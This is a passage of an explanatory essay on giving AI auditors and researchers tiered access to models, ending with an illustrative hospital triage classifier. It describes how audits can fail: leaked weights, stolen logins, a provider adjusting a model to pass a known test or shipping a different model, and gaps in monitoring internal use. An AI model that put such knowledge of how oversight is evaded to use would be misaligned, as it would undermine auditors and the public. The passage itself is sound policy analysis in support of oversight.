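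The provider would still have to inspect the results, because malicious code could hide the model's parameters in them. A provider that sees the test in advance could also adjust the model to pass it. To prevent this, the provider could cryptographically commit to one version of the model before the auditor submits the code, as the lender does in the *Confidential Guardian* audit.

Someone may be able to reconstruct a model's weights even if they stay on the provider's computers. Casper and colleagues point out that some intermediate results, such as weights multiplied by activations, may be enough to recover parameters. They suggest a process for settling disputes when a provider objects to an auditor's request.

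Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging sessions and reviewing query patterns. The logs can help detect misuse, but they also let the provider see exactly what an auditor is investigating. If the auditor suspects the provider of hiding a fault, it would be safer for a third party to keep the logs.

### What can go wrong?

Anyone who steals an auditor's login can get everything the auditor could. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data. Hardware security keys make such theft harder, and automatic expiry stops a login from working after the audit ends.

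Recipients can also pool what they receive. If a provider adds separate random noise to each customer's scores, a group of customers can average out the noise, as one customer can by repeating a query. Giving everyone the same noise for the same input prevents this, but someone in a higher tier can still share their more detailed outputs.

An auditor who works for several companies might also pass on what they learned at one of them. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of this, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

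A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work of one evaluator, Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research could decide who gets access.

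Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

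Independent researchers may not get access to any of the higher tiers. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that a lack of suitable access could determine which projects they pursued. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between what AI companies' employees and outside safety researchers can use.

Tiered access could make this worse if providers use it to justify cutting public outputs. Without log-probabilities, customers could no longer use them to detect unannounced model updates, and researchers outside the approved group could not check the auditors' conclusions.

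Finally, the public may get a different model from the one the auditors tested. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation. An auditor can check a classifier by sending the same inputs through an ordinary account. If the public version gives a different label for 1% of inputs, 299 random comparisons have a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference. This check is harder for language models, because their answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

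Even testing the right version can miss serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The finished model's logits and gradients would not show auditors how the company used or monitored it internally.

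### An illustration: a hospital triage classifier

Imagine a company that sells hospitals a neural network for deciding which patients a doctor should see first. It uses 40 features, such as age, pulse and blood test results, to estimate each patient's risk of needing intensive care. The company could set up these tiers:

| Recipient | Output | Precision | Query cap | Remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
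| Patient | Urgency band and main reasons | Three bands | One report per visit | Someone who steals the report learns about the patient's health |
| Triage nurse | Urgency band and a flag for uncertain cases | Three bands | One answer per registered patient | Weak membership tests |
| Hospital safety team | Calibrated risk score | Three decimals | 200 real patients a day | Distillation; stronger membership tests |
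| Outside researcher | Risk score for invented patients | One decimal | 2,000 per project | A rough copy of the model |
| Vetted auditor | Logits and gradients, inside the company's secure environment | Full | 20,000 over 20 working days | A stolen login; parameters hidden in the exported results |

*This is an illustration. The limits are invented and would need testing on a real model.*

The safety team's cap wouldn't prevent the hospital from copying the model. At 200 patients a day, a hospital would collect 73,000 scores in a year, more than the 25,000 to 50,000 queries in the distillation experiments described earlier. The company can't lower the cap without leaving patients unscored, so it would have to rely on its contract with the hospital.

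The auditor might not need gradients either. To find out whether the model relies on something irrelevant, such as which ward took the blood sample, the auditor could change each of the 40 features in turn for 300 patients and compare the scores. This would take about 12,000 queries, within the cap. Gradients would give similar information with 300 queries, but the company could offer scores alone if it accepted a slower audit.

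If the model were a logistic regression instead, 41 exact scores would reveal all its parameters, and scores rounded to three decimals would reveal them approximately. The safety team could then copy the model on the first day, and withholding gradients from the auditor would do little to keep it secret. The tiers would still help protect the patients whose records the company used for training, because bands reveal less than scores do about whether a record was in the training data.
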